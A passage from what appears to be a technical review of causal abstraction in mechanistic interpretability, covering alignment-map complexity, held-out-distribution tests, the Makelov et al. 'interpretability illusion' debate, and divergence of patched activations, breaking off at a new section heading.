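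Linear maps can also produce accidental matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a linear map finds features that have no causal connection to the proposed variable but imitate it after a swap, and shows experimentally that some linear maps do find them. On tasks that needed a more expressive map, rotations failed to recover anything meaningful. Combining a rotation with a further linear map gave the search more freedom, but also more chances of finding a spurious route. In one case, the subject's gender came to control the verb's grammatical number. *Parasite Features* recommends using expressive maps where simple ones fail, and then checking carefully whether the apparent causal route is real.

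Another proposal restricts the algorithm instead of the map. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites Sutter and colleagues' theorem and suggests taking hypotheses from linguistics, which offers precise rules for sounds, word forms and sentence structure. This would keep researchers from trying arbitrary algorithms until one fits. But the theorem applies to well-motivated algorithms too, so if two linguistic theories give the same answers and differ only in their intermediate steps, an unrestricted map will fit both.

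### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers who use probes faced the same problem years earlier. A complex probe can predict almost anything from a network's activations, because it can memorize the answers or compute them itself. Sutter and colleagues recount that the field tried several remedies and never settled on one. Each remedy has a counterpart for alignment maps.

The control task, a remedy that Arora and colleagues have already applied to DAS, may fail to detect a map that computes the variable itself. Such a map may do well on the real task and badly on the arbitrary control task, because whether two objects are equal is easier to learn than a random assignment. The difference between the scores would then make the match look better than it is.

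Some probing researchers measured description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help. Without help, a thousand yes-or-no answers take a thousand bits. A probe that only memorizes the answers saves nothing, because they have to be transmitted as part of the probe. Learning a rule does save bits, whether or not the network uses that rule. For alignment maps, the useful figure would therefore be the difference in description length between a trained network and an untrained copy.

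The simplest option is to report accuracy for a range of maps, from rotations to large RevNets. In the 410M Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, so its score contained no information about what the model had learned. The complexity needed for a perfect match was informative, because it fell as training went on, presumably because the map has less to compute once the model has learned the task.

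Researchers still have to choose a cutoff. A match that requires two RevNet layers is better evidence than one that requires eight, but nobody has a principled reason to accept two and reject three. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The linear map's score followed the 410M model's actual ability most closely, which suggests that the linear map is the right one here, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have been doing part of the task too. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise examining the trade-off.

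### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept a minimal notion of implementation, on which a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable map exists, even a bizarre one. They argue that a good explanation must also generalize, meaning that it should help us predict what the system will do in cases we have not yet examined. On this view, the theorem shows that implementation is easy to achieve, but it doesn't make explanation any easier.

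The lookup table makes this position attractive. Its match holds for every base and source, so in one sense it generalizes perfectly. But a map like this can't help us predict anything, because to build it we had to know in advance the algorithm's answer for every pair and activations that would produce that answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that accepting it as an implementation still has a drawback. If what an internal state represents depends on which algorithm the system implements, loose standards for implementation could lead to too many claims about what networks represent.

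They also argue that nobody could learn the maps that the theorem requires. This is true of the lookup table, but the problem remains, because gradient descent learned nonlinear maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments that scored almost perfectly on new pairs. It did so for both equality-based algorithms in every layer of the trained network, and for two rival algorithms at once in a related logic task. The only algorithm for hierarchical equality that it could not fit as well was the one that carries the first object's identity, apparently because of the size of the RevNet. High scores on untrained networks show that the learned maps can fit an algorithm without using anything the network has learned.

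So a good score on new pairs of the same kind is not a strict enough test of generalization. A map that has learned to compare vectors will predict the result of the next swap correctly, but this success comes from the map and would occur with many other networks. A result from Sutter and colleagues suggests how a stricter test could work. In indirect object identification, the perfect match with the untrained 410M model disappeared when the test sentences contained only names absent from the map's training data, while the match with the trained model remained.

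## Testing a match on inputs of a new kind

New names are one of several things a researcher can hold out when fitting an alignment map. Many experiments hold out only a random share of the pairs, which tests whether the map works on more pairs of the same kind. A stricter test uses a held-out distribution, meaning test inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit the map. The way these inputs differ determines what the test can expose.

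### Six ways to hold inputs out

The table ranks six kinds of test from least to most revealing. Each test after the first can expose a coincidence that the one above it misses.

| What is new | Coincidence it exposes | Coincidence it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing of old inputs | The map has memorized the outputs for particular pairs | The map has memorized the variable's value for each input |
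| Inputs from the same generator | The map has memorized the variable's value for each input | The map recognizes particular names |
| Entities, such as names or cities | The map recognizes particular names | The map relies on a cue in the template |
| Templates or wording | The map relies on a cue in the template | The site carries another variable that always agreed with the proposed one |
| Combinations of variable values | The site carries another variable that always agreed with the proposed one | The site only favors certain output words |
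| The task | The site only favors certain output words | The site carries something else that both tasks share |

Testing a map on new pairs of base and source may not reveal memorization. 1,000 inputs make a million pairs, and a map that has memorized the variables' values for those inputs can get every pair right. Testing on new inputs reveals this, but they may still be similar to the old ones. If a generator draws two names for each sentence from a list of 100, then 1,000 sentences used to fit the map contain each name about 20 times. The map can learn the names one by one, and new sentences will rarely contain a name that wasn't used in fitting.

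Holding out names detects that kind of map, but not a map that performs the task itself. Flexible maps probably did this for untrained networks on the hierarchical equality task.

Testing with new wording showed that the match a search had found in an untrained copy of LLaMA-7B was accidental. But in the equal-inputs puzzle, a site that is labeled X2 but actually carries X1 would pass with any wording, as long as X1 and X2 stay equal. Detecting the mistake requires a source input where they differ, such as X1 = 1 and X2 = 0.

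Some accidental matches hold for every combination of values. If the variable alone determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no", a site that only makes one word more likely than the other will always pass the test. A task in which the same variable should lead to different words can reveal such a match.

The table ranks tests by what they can expose, not by how hard they are to pass. On RAVEL, for example, DAS scored slightly lower on new entities than on new wordings. A test further down the table doesn't replace the ones above it. If X1 and X2 are always equal in the new task too, the wrong label will pass again.

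### Different names for fitting and testing

Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect matches for indirect object identification in untrained Pythia models. Their fitting and test sets shared no sentences, but the same names could appear in both.

They then repeated the experiment on the 410M model, again in layer 12, with completely different names for fitting and testing. They tried a linear map and RevNets with 8 and 16 layers. None of these maps produced a match on the untrained model. On the trained model, the RevNets still matched perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably high.

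Sutter and colleagues say in their discussion section that the learned map fails to generalize when the names differ, but their detailed results show this failure only for the untrained model. A failure on both models would have suggested that the match with the trained model was accidental too.

A likely explanation is that each name produces a different, arbitrary pattern of activations in an untrained model. A map can learn the patterns for "Juana" and "Kristi", but this doesn't help it with "Mary". The trained model probably computes something about the order of the names and stores it in the same form for all names.

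However, the map in this experiment has to both read the order of the names from the source and return activations that make the model prefer the right name from the base. New names could interfere with either step. A researcher could separate the two by using new names only in the sources, which tests the reading, and then only in the bases, which tests whether the model still produces the right name.

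It would also help to report the score on the names used to fit the map next to the score on the new names. A map that scores well on the first set but at chance on the second has learned the names it was fitted on. If it scores at chance on both, the search has failed, as it did for one of the trained models in the earlier experiments.

The result is a strong reason to hold out entities in any experiment with a flexible map, although it comes from only one model, one layer and one algorithm. The trained model's success also doesn't establish that the model computes the variable, because a RevNet could combine several features the model has learned and do the last step itself.

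### Predicting which new inputs a model gets right

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation should help us predict new cases. If so, one practical test is to find a site on familiar inputs and use it to predict whether the model will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they chose two kinds of change to the prompts that should not affect the correct method of solving it but that made the model less accurate.

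| Task | Variable at the site | Usual accuracy | Accuracy after each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Position of the name | 98% | Chinese names, 83%; reworded as a question about a story, 71% |
| Is a price within a bracket? | Above the lower bound; below the upper bound | 96% | £ instead of $, 91%; typos, 80% |
| Country of a city | Country | 90% | Japanese template, 86%; both worked examples from one country, 78% |
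| Multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the answer | 65% | Options labelled Alfa to Delta, 60%; extra option "The correct answer is A", 55% |
| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter | Refusal | 97% | Longer passages, 96%; reworded question, 92% |

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the new input as the source and inputs that the model is known to answer correctly as bases. For a new input s and k such bases, the score is

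$$f(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i, s) = A(b_i, s)\big].$$

The method measures the IIA of a single source, s. Nobody has checked the model's answer to s, so the researcher infers the variable's value from that answer. If the model answers that Lyon is in France, the researcher copies the activations at the country site into prompts about ten other cities and counts how often the answer is then "France". A high IIA predicts that the original answer was right.

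To see why this works, suppose both worked examples in the prompt are cities in Suriname, and the model outputs "Suriname" for Lyon too. It may have copied the country from the examples while the site still encoded "France". The swaps then produce "France", which differs from the original answer, so the score is low. Or the unusual prompt may have left the site with an unclear value, in which case the swaps produce a mixture of countries and the score is also low. When the model answers correctly, it has usually computed the answer in the familiar way, through the site.

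The method should do worse on errors of fact. If the model has learned that Lyon is in Belgium, the site may carry "Belgium" clearly, and every swap will agree with the wrong answer. The method also needs a site at the right stage of the computation. A site that carries only the final answer would predict nothing, because it would agree with the model on every input, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

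Huang and colleagues compared this with simpler predictors, including the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own output) and a correctness probe (a linear classifier trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones). They scored each predictor by its AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

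The table gives some of the results. The confidence column shows the best of four versions, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt.

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price bracket, usual prompts | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price bracket, £ instead of $ | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, usual prompts | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
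| Indirect objects, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country, usual prompts | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| Country, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam questions, usual prompts | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, usual prompts | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On the usual prompts, the probe often does as well as simulation or better. But changing the currency sign lowered its score from 0.955 to 0.627, and rewording the sentences about indirect objects lowered it to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Many features of the activations correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, and the probe cannot distinguish the ones the model uses from the others.

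A probe did slightly better when trained at the causal site, scoring 0.693 with the changed currency sign and 0.806 with Chinese names, but this was still well below simulation. Value probing, which uses a classifier to read the variable's value at the site and takes the classifier's certainty as the prediction, scored 0.777 and 0.611 on the same two tests. Both methods only read the site, while simulation also checks that the site's value has the usual effect on the output.

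Simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changed prompts and averaged 13.84% higher than the earlier methods. Its advantage grew as the task got harder. With two Vietnamese cities as worked examples, the model named the right country 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With two cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored 0.74, while simulation still scored 0.93.

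The advantage was small or absent where researchers know little about the mechanism. Exam questions on law and algebra share little more than their multiple-choice format. A site can also become less useful after a fairly ordinary change, as in the drop from 0.919 to 0.772 on the reworded Harry Potter question.

These experiments suggest that if two sites both have an IIA of 0.98, the one that also predicts the model's errors gives the more useful explanation. On familiar inputs, sites with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some sites in earlier layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes the values at these sites whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

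### Moving a site to another construction

A demanding test is to fit a site on one task and try it, unchanged, on another that should use the same variable. English grammar provides suitable tasks. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes several words earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so "liked" needs an object after it, such as "him". Many theories of grammar treat questions, relative clauses and several other constructions as cases of the same dependency between filler and gap.

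Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models do so too. The variable is whether the sentence contains a filler. At each layer and word position, they used DAS to fit a single direction for this variable on six constructions, then tested the direction on a seventh. One of the seven is the cleft, as in "It was the boy that the man liked", which they paired with "It was clear that the man liked".

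They measured the effect of a swap by how far it shifts the log-odds from the base's next word to the source's, as Arora and colleagues had in their work on English grammar. At each position they took the largest average effect over all layers. Taking the largest makes even a useless direction look somewhat effective, so the results need to be compared with the controls.

The experiment had two controls. The first was subject-verb agreement ("the boy … is", "the boys … are"), which also links distant words but involves no gap. The second used the same next words as the real task. After "some man ran", a sentence can end with a period, while "some man liked" needs a word like "him". A direction that only favored the period over "him" would have a large effect on this control. In single-clause sentences, the effect on held-out constructions was significantly larger than the effect on either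 control at every position.

The seven constructions need different next words, which allows a further check. After "The boy who the man liked", the next word should be "was", not a period, so transfer to relative clauses can't come from a direction that only promotes periods. But transfer to relative clauses and to questions embedded in other sentences was noticeably weaker than transfer to the other constructions.

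The sites were also less general than the linguists' variable. Swaps worked better when the fillers in the two sentences were both people ("who") or both things ("what"), even within one construction. The distinction between people and things plays no role in standard accounts of these sentences. The direction seems to encode both the presence of a filler and something about its kind.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the test on a much smaller scale. Their model has the GPT-2 Small architecture and was trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They compared questions ("What did the student read?") with topicalization ("The book, the author read"), which is very rare.

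| Direction fitted on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

We can compare each transferred direction with one fitted on the construction being tested. The direction fitted on topicalization keeps 74% of the effect on questions, and the direction fitted on questions keeps 63% of the effect on topicalization. Desai and Nair had expected better transfer from the common construction (questions) to the rare one (topicalization). The difference disappeared in versions of the model with more training.

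The numbers don't measure how often the model's preferred word changed. An effect of 6.21 multiplies the odds in favor of the source's word by about 500. If the model had preferred the base's word by 1,000 to 1, it would still prefer that word after the swap. A transfer experiment should therefore report IIA as well.

The effects grew with training. For questions, the effect rose from about 0.8 after one million words to about 3 after ten million and 10.56 after 100 million. A search that could produce the effect in any network would have produced it at the start. But Desai and Nair tested no control constructions and warn that punctuation could be a confound. If the two constructions share a cue such as punctuation, the site could transfer between them without carrying the variable.

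### When a transfer fails

A failed transfer has at least three possible causes. The match may have been accidental. The network may process the new inputs differently. Or the variable may be where the researcher thinks it is, but the map used to locate it is badly fitted.

The equal-inputs puzzle gives a simple example of a bad fit, this time with the variable correctly labeled as X1. Suppose one neuron holds X1, a second holds X2, and the network outputs 1 if the first neuron is above 0.6. If the fitting set contains only (0,0) and (1,1), the two neurons always change together, so swapping the first neuron and swapping along the diagonal between the two neurons both succeed on all four pairs. DAS could return either one.

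Now the researcher adds the inputs (0,1) and (1,0). Copying along the diagonal from the source (1,0) into the base (0,0) moves each neuron only halfway, to 0.5, so the network outputs 0 instead of 1. The diagonal gives the right output on 11 of the 16 pairs (69%), while the first neuron alone is still right on all of them. Only the direction is wrong, but the researcher could easily conclude that the network doesn't use X1. Refitting the direction on all four inputs would correct it.

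Before interpreting a failure, a researcher should check that the network answers the new inputs correctly without any swap, and that the match holds on fresh inputs of the old kind. If the match fails on the fresh old inputs too, the map has overfitted or the search got stuck, and the remedy is more data or a new random start. If the match fails only on the new inputs, it helps to refit the map with them included.

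| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One map fitted on both kinds of input works on both, and on a third kind | The first map was badly fitted |
| Each kind of input needs its own map, and both maps hold up on further new inputs | The network uses another mechanism, or stores the variable in another form |
| The same search on an untrained copy also succeeds on the old inputs and fails on the new ones | The old score is no evidence of a lawful match |

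The third kind of input in the first row is important because a flexible map fitted on the other two could match each through a separate coincidence, and would then fail on the third. For the same reason, the new map should be no more flexible than the old one.

Pairing a new input with an old one gives more detail. When the new input is the source and the old one is the base, the swap tests whether new inputs set the site in the usual way, as in Huang and colleagues' simulation. With the roles reversed, it tests whether the later layers still respond to the site on a new input. If only the first kind of swap succeeds, the site still carries the variable on new inputs, but something downstream has changed. If only the second succeeds, the later layers still use the site, but new inputs set it differently or not at all.

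Boguraev and colleagues found a failure that is harder to classify. They applied directions fitted on one-clause sentences to sentences with two clauses. The directions worked for the first few words, stopped working around the first verb, and gradually recovered toward the last verb. The first words are the same in both kinds of sentence, so a model that processes text from left to right can't yet distinguish the two. The first verb in a two-clause sentence has to be one like "say", which can introduce another clause, and the one-clause sentences didn't require such verbs.

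An accidental match is unlikely here, because the effect returns at the end of the sentence. The model may handle the middle of a long sentence differently, or the fitting set may have contained too few kinds of verb. Fitting directions on sentences of both lengths together would help decide between these explanations. If one direction worked at every position, including in sentences with three clauses, the problem was probably in the original fit.

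In the price-bracket task, the researcher may need to change the algorithm itself. Huang and colleagues observed that Llama might answer "No" without checking the upper bound when the amount is below the lower bound. If so, a site for "below the upper bound" would fail on every new source whose amount is too low, however well the map was fitted. An algorithm that makes the second check only when the first succeeds would predict those failures. The researcher can test this algorithm on amounts above the lower bound, where the site should work again.

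## When the swap itself produces the match

An accidental match can also come from the intervention. A swap puts the network into a state it did not compute itself, so the output may follow the algorithm because of the swap rather than because of anything the network does in an ordinary run. Tests with new names, wording or tasks change only the inputs, so they may never expose this kind of match.

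### Combining an unused direction with an inactive one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can itself produce the match when the site is a direction in a layer. A swap along a direction can change the output only if the direction's value differs between base and source and changing that value affects the output. A direction that carries a variable meets both conditions. But a direction can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions: one that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and one that would affect the output if its value changed but has the same value on every input. Makelov and colleagues call the second one dormant.

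A small rearrangement of their toy network shows the effect in two dimensions. The network copies its input x to its output through a direct connection. Beside this connection is a layer of two neurons, where h₁ is always x and h₂ is always 0. The output is

$$y = x + 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2.$$

In an ordinary run, the layer contributes nothing. If the base is x = 1, with activations (1, 0), and the source is x = 5, with activations (5, 0), the difference between their activations is (4, 0). The projection of this difference onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is (2, 2), so a swap along the diagonal changes the base activations to (3, 2).

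| Copied from source to base | Layer after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonal direction | (3, 2) | 5 |

Swapping the diagonal produces the source's output, although swapping the whole layer doesn't change the output. This holds for every base and source, because the swap adds half the difference between the two inputs to h₂, and the output weight doubles that to the full difference. The claim that the diagonal carries x therefore has an IIA of 100% on all possible pairs, so testing on held-out inputs can't lower it. DAS could easily return this direction, since its objective depends only on the outputs after the swap.

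### The case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small for the indirect object identification task. Each layer has attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP, and adds their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. According to Wang and colleagues, heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names into the residual stream, and later heads use it to choose the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output.

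The researchers used DAS to fit one direction for the order of the names in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on a new template and new names, objects and places. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, and how often the model then gave the other name. A reduction of 100% means that the preference disappeared.

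| Swap | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, "unused" means unused by the three main heads that copy the correct name. Removing the unused part of the direction barely changes the effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect seems to depend on where the MLP is in the model rather than on what it computes. They expect to find such directions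 in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model.

They reported the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the unused part of that direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object to calling these cases illusions. They regard the cases as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. A layer's activations vary along some directions as the input changes, and the next layer's weights ignore certain directions. These two sets of directions need not be perpendicular, so even a direction that truly carries a variable will usually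 have a part that the next layer ignores. Removing that part may weaken the swap.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the original toy network, in which the direct connection is a third neuron in the same layer. The activations are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Both sides agree that the third neuron carries x. Removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect, giving 1.8 instead of 5 for the inputs 1 and 5. The test would then reject the correct site.

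This figure comes from using a vector of the wrong length. The formula for a swap along one direction requires length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. After rescaling, the swap gives 5, the full effect. However, the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because the output weights respond to only one direction in this layer and both remainders lie along it. The test therefore can't distinguish the right site from the wrong one here, though it can in the two-neuron version, where the direct connection is outside the layer. The result depends on where we draw the boundary of the layer, which supports the reply's broader point even though the calculation fails.

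Wu and colleagues also observe that a network like this can be described as computing x − x + x. In the two-neuron layer, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 contributes +x to the output and the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, contributes −x. These contributions cancel, and the direct connection adds x. The swap changes only one of the layer's two contributions. The algebra is equally consistent with this description and with the one in which the layer does nothing.

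Makelov and colleagues had already considered the cancelling description and thought it unlikely for GPT-2. It would require strong signals that cancel almost exactly, possibly in every MLP between the heads that write the signal and those that use it. Training would also play no role, since the random MLP contained such a direction too. They concede that nobody has a good definition of the true explanation, and that their toy example looks legitimate in rotated coordinates. Their argument depends partly on treating heads and MLPs as natural units, which they do because these parts tend to do different jobs.

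The two groups also disagree about the evidence. Wu and colleagues consider 4.2% a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Their own search reached an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that a large reduction in preference can be trivial. If the model's probability for the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had explained in their original paper that they did not rely on changed answers because several components usually contribute to the same task, so one component may matter without changing the answer on its own. A reduction of 46.7% is far from trivial at GPT-2's typical preference, which it would lower from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1.

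The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers found each direction by searching on a single pair of facts, then tested it on the same pair. The algorithm it matches is "return the source's answer", which gives no information about how the model recalls facts.

Geiger then joined the original team for the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which keeps the title and the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It is still unclear whether a subspace carries a variable if the subspace's effect cancels out in every ordinary run, and whether components such as MLPs are the right units for deciding this. Both groups' results support the direction in the residual stream.

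The IIA of 4.2% in the GPT-2 case would not have convinced anyone, so that case is not an example of a misleadingly high IIA. The two-neuron network shows that such an example is possible. In both networks, a swap along the direction does push the output the predicted way. The claim that the network's answer normally depends on the layer needs more evidence, and swapping the whole layer is an easy way to look for it. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because no direct connection bypasses it.

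### States that no input produces

The diagonal swap left the second neuron at 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that swaps very often create unnatural states. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the disc. Coordinate swaps are certain to stay inside the natural region only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property.

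To measure the divergence, the paper compares a cloud of natural activations with a cloud of patched ones, meaning activations after the intervention. Its main measure is the earth mover's distance. For two samples of N points, this is the average distance the points must move to turn one cloud into the other under the best possible pairing σ:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\sigma}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_i - \hat h_{\sigma(i)}\big\rVert.$$

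The baseline is the distance between two natural samples. Three common methods exceeded it: DAS, sparse autoencoders, and adding the average difference between two classes. The paper stresses that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks each patched activation a separately. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a is from the natural mean μ relative to the natural spread Σ:

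$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the library flags activations with D above 2. It labels them harmless if the effect of the patch is under 10% of the original difference in the model's output, and pernicious otherwise. In 768 dimensions, however, a typical natural activation from a bell-shaped distribution has a D of about 28, so the threshold for D must grow with the number of dimensions unless the distance is rescaled. A successful swap should also have a large effect, so the label "pernicious" is better read as a reason to investigate.

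### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't change the network's output. Suppose later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. If a swap replaces 3 with 1 in a context where only values near 3 normally occur, the combination of value and context is new, but the output is the same. A claim about how the intermediate steps work could still be wrong, because those steps may respond to the exact value before the difference disappears.

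The harmful cases involve what the paper calls hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs but become active after the intervention. Its worked example has four activations and three hidden units, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

$$u_1 = 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5,\quad u_2 = h_2 - 0.5,\quad u_3 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4.$$

The network outputs class A if any unit is above zero. The average difference between the natural A and B activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this difference to each B activation to turn it into an A activation.

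| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, but the first success comes entirely from u₃, which is zero on all natural inputs. Recording which units become active would reveal this, but the output alone would not.

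Such a state can also cause errors when the context changes. The paper adds a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. When this signal is 0.8, the first shifted activation leads to C instead of A, although the same signal changes none of the natural results. An intervention that works in one context may therefore fail in another for reasons unrelated to the variable. The paper recommends testing interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

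### Reducing the divergence

One remedy is to add a term to the DAS training objective. Suppose a swap should leave the network with the base's value of one variable and the source's value of another. The researcher collects natural inputs that already have this combination and averages their activations. The added term pulls the patched activations toward this average, while the usual term still rewards the output the algorithm predicts.

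The paper tried this on the price-bracket task in Alpaca. With a small weight on the extra term, the divergence fell and IIA stayed about the same. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the extra term alone lowered the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was above 99% in both cases, but maps with less divergence scored higher on held-out classes. Across 30 fitted maps, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in the held-out score.

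This suggests that a map fitted only to outputs can exploit unnatural states that don't carry over to new inputs, but the evidence comes from a very simple task. The method reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It also needs natural examples of the required combination, and in the Alpaca experiment the dataset contained so few that the researchers had to generate more.

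### Swapped values and directly set values

The theory of causal abstraction has two requirements that differ in which states they cover. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines both. In simplified notation, each asks that

$$\tau\big(L(x;\ \text{site} \leftarrow s)\big) = H\big(\tau(x);\ \text{variable} \leftarrow \tau(s)\big).$$

As with exact transformations, intervening on the network L as it runs on input x and then translating with τ must give the same result as intervening on the algorithm H. A constructive abstraction requires this equality to hold for every value s that the experimenter could write into the site. An interchange abstraction requires it only for values that the site takes on some real input. If the experimenter sets several sites at once, each value may come from a different input, so the combination may not occur on any real input.

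The handmade equality network shows what the stronger requirement adds. Earlier, we gave it an extra neuron that stays at zero for all three shapes but forces the answer False whenever it is above zero. If this neuron belongs to the site for Y1, the network still passes every swap, because every source supplies a zero. But if we set the neuron directly to 0.2, the map has to translate the new pattern as either Y1 = True or Y1 = False. In either case, the algorithm outputs True when Y2 has the same value as Y1, but the network outputs False. No map can therefore satisfy the constructive requirement, so setting the neuron directly reveals its effect without any new shape. If the researcher leaves the neuron out of both sites, however, neither requirement tests it.

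The diagonal direction passes even the stronger test. Its value corresponds to the sum h₁ + h₂, which equals x in every ordinary run. If we set the sum to any c and leave the difference h₁ − h₂ at x, then h₂ is (c − x)/2 and the output is c. This match relies on the version of the definition that allows rotated coordinates. If sites must consist of whole neurons, it fails under both requirements.

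| Coincidence | Swaps from real runs | Directly set values | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site carries X1 but the label is X2, and the two are equal on all tested inputs | Survives | Survives | A source with X1 ≠ X2 |
| The site includes a disruptive neuron that no tested input activates | Survives | Fails | Setting the neuron, or an input that activates it |
| The site combines an unused direction with an inactive one | Survives | Survives | Swapping the whole layer |

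Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps also concerns swaps, so their lookup table needs entries only for values that come from real runs.

Requiring agreement on more interventions is not necessarily better, because a wider set also includes states that have little to do with the network's normal operation. If the equality network only ever receives the three shapes, its extra neuron never becomes active and the algorithm describes every ordinary run correctly, so the failure at 0.2 is an artefact of the test. If the network may later receive circles, the same failure is a useful warning. Successes are ambiguous too, because an extreme value may produce the predicted output through a hidden pathway. Some published experiments multiply a feature's natural value by as much as 15.

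If a test fails when a value is set directly, a researcher can search for a real input that produces a similar state. If a swap succeeds, they can look for a third input that naturally has the combination of values the swap was meant to create. For example, in hierarchical equality, a swap that makes Y1 and Y2 both True should leave the later layers in much the same state as an ordinary input with two equal pairs. This check is impossible when no such input exists, as when two variables are equal on every input the network can receive. A swap that gives them different values then puts the network in a state that no input produces, and the researcher must decide how much to trust the result.

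## When several algorithms fit after every input has been tested

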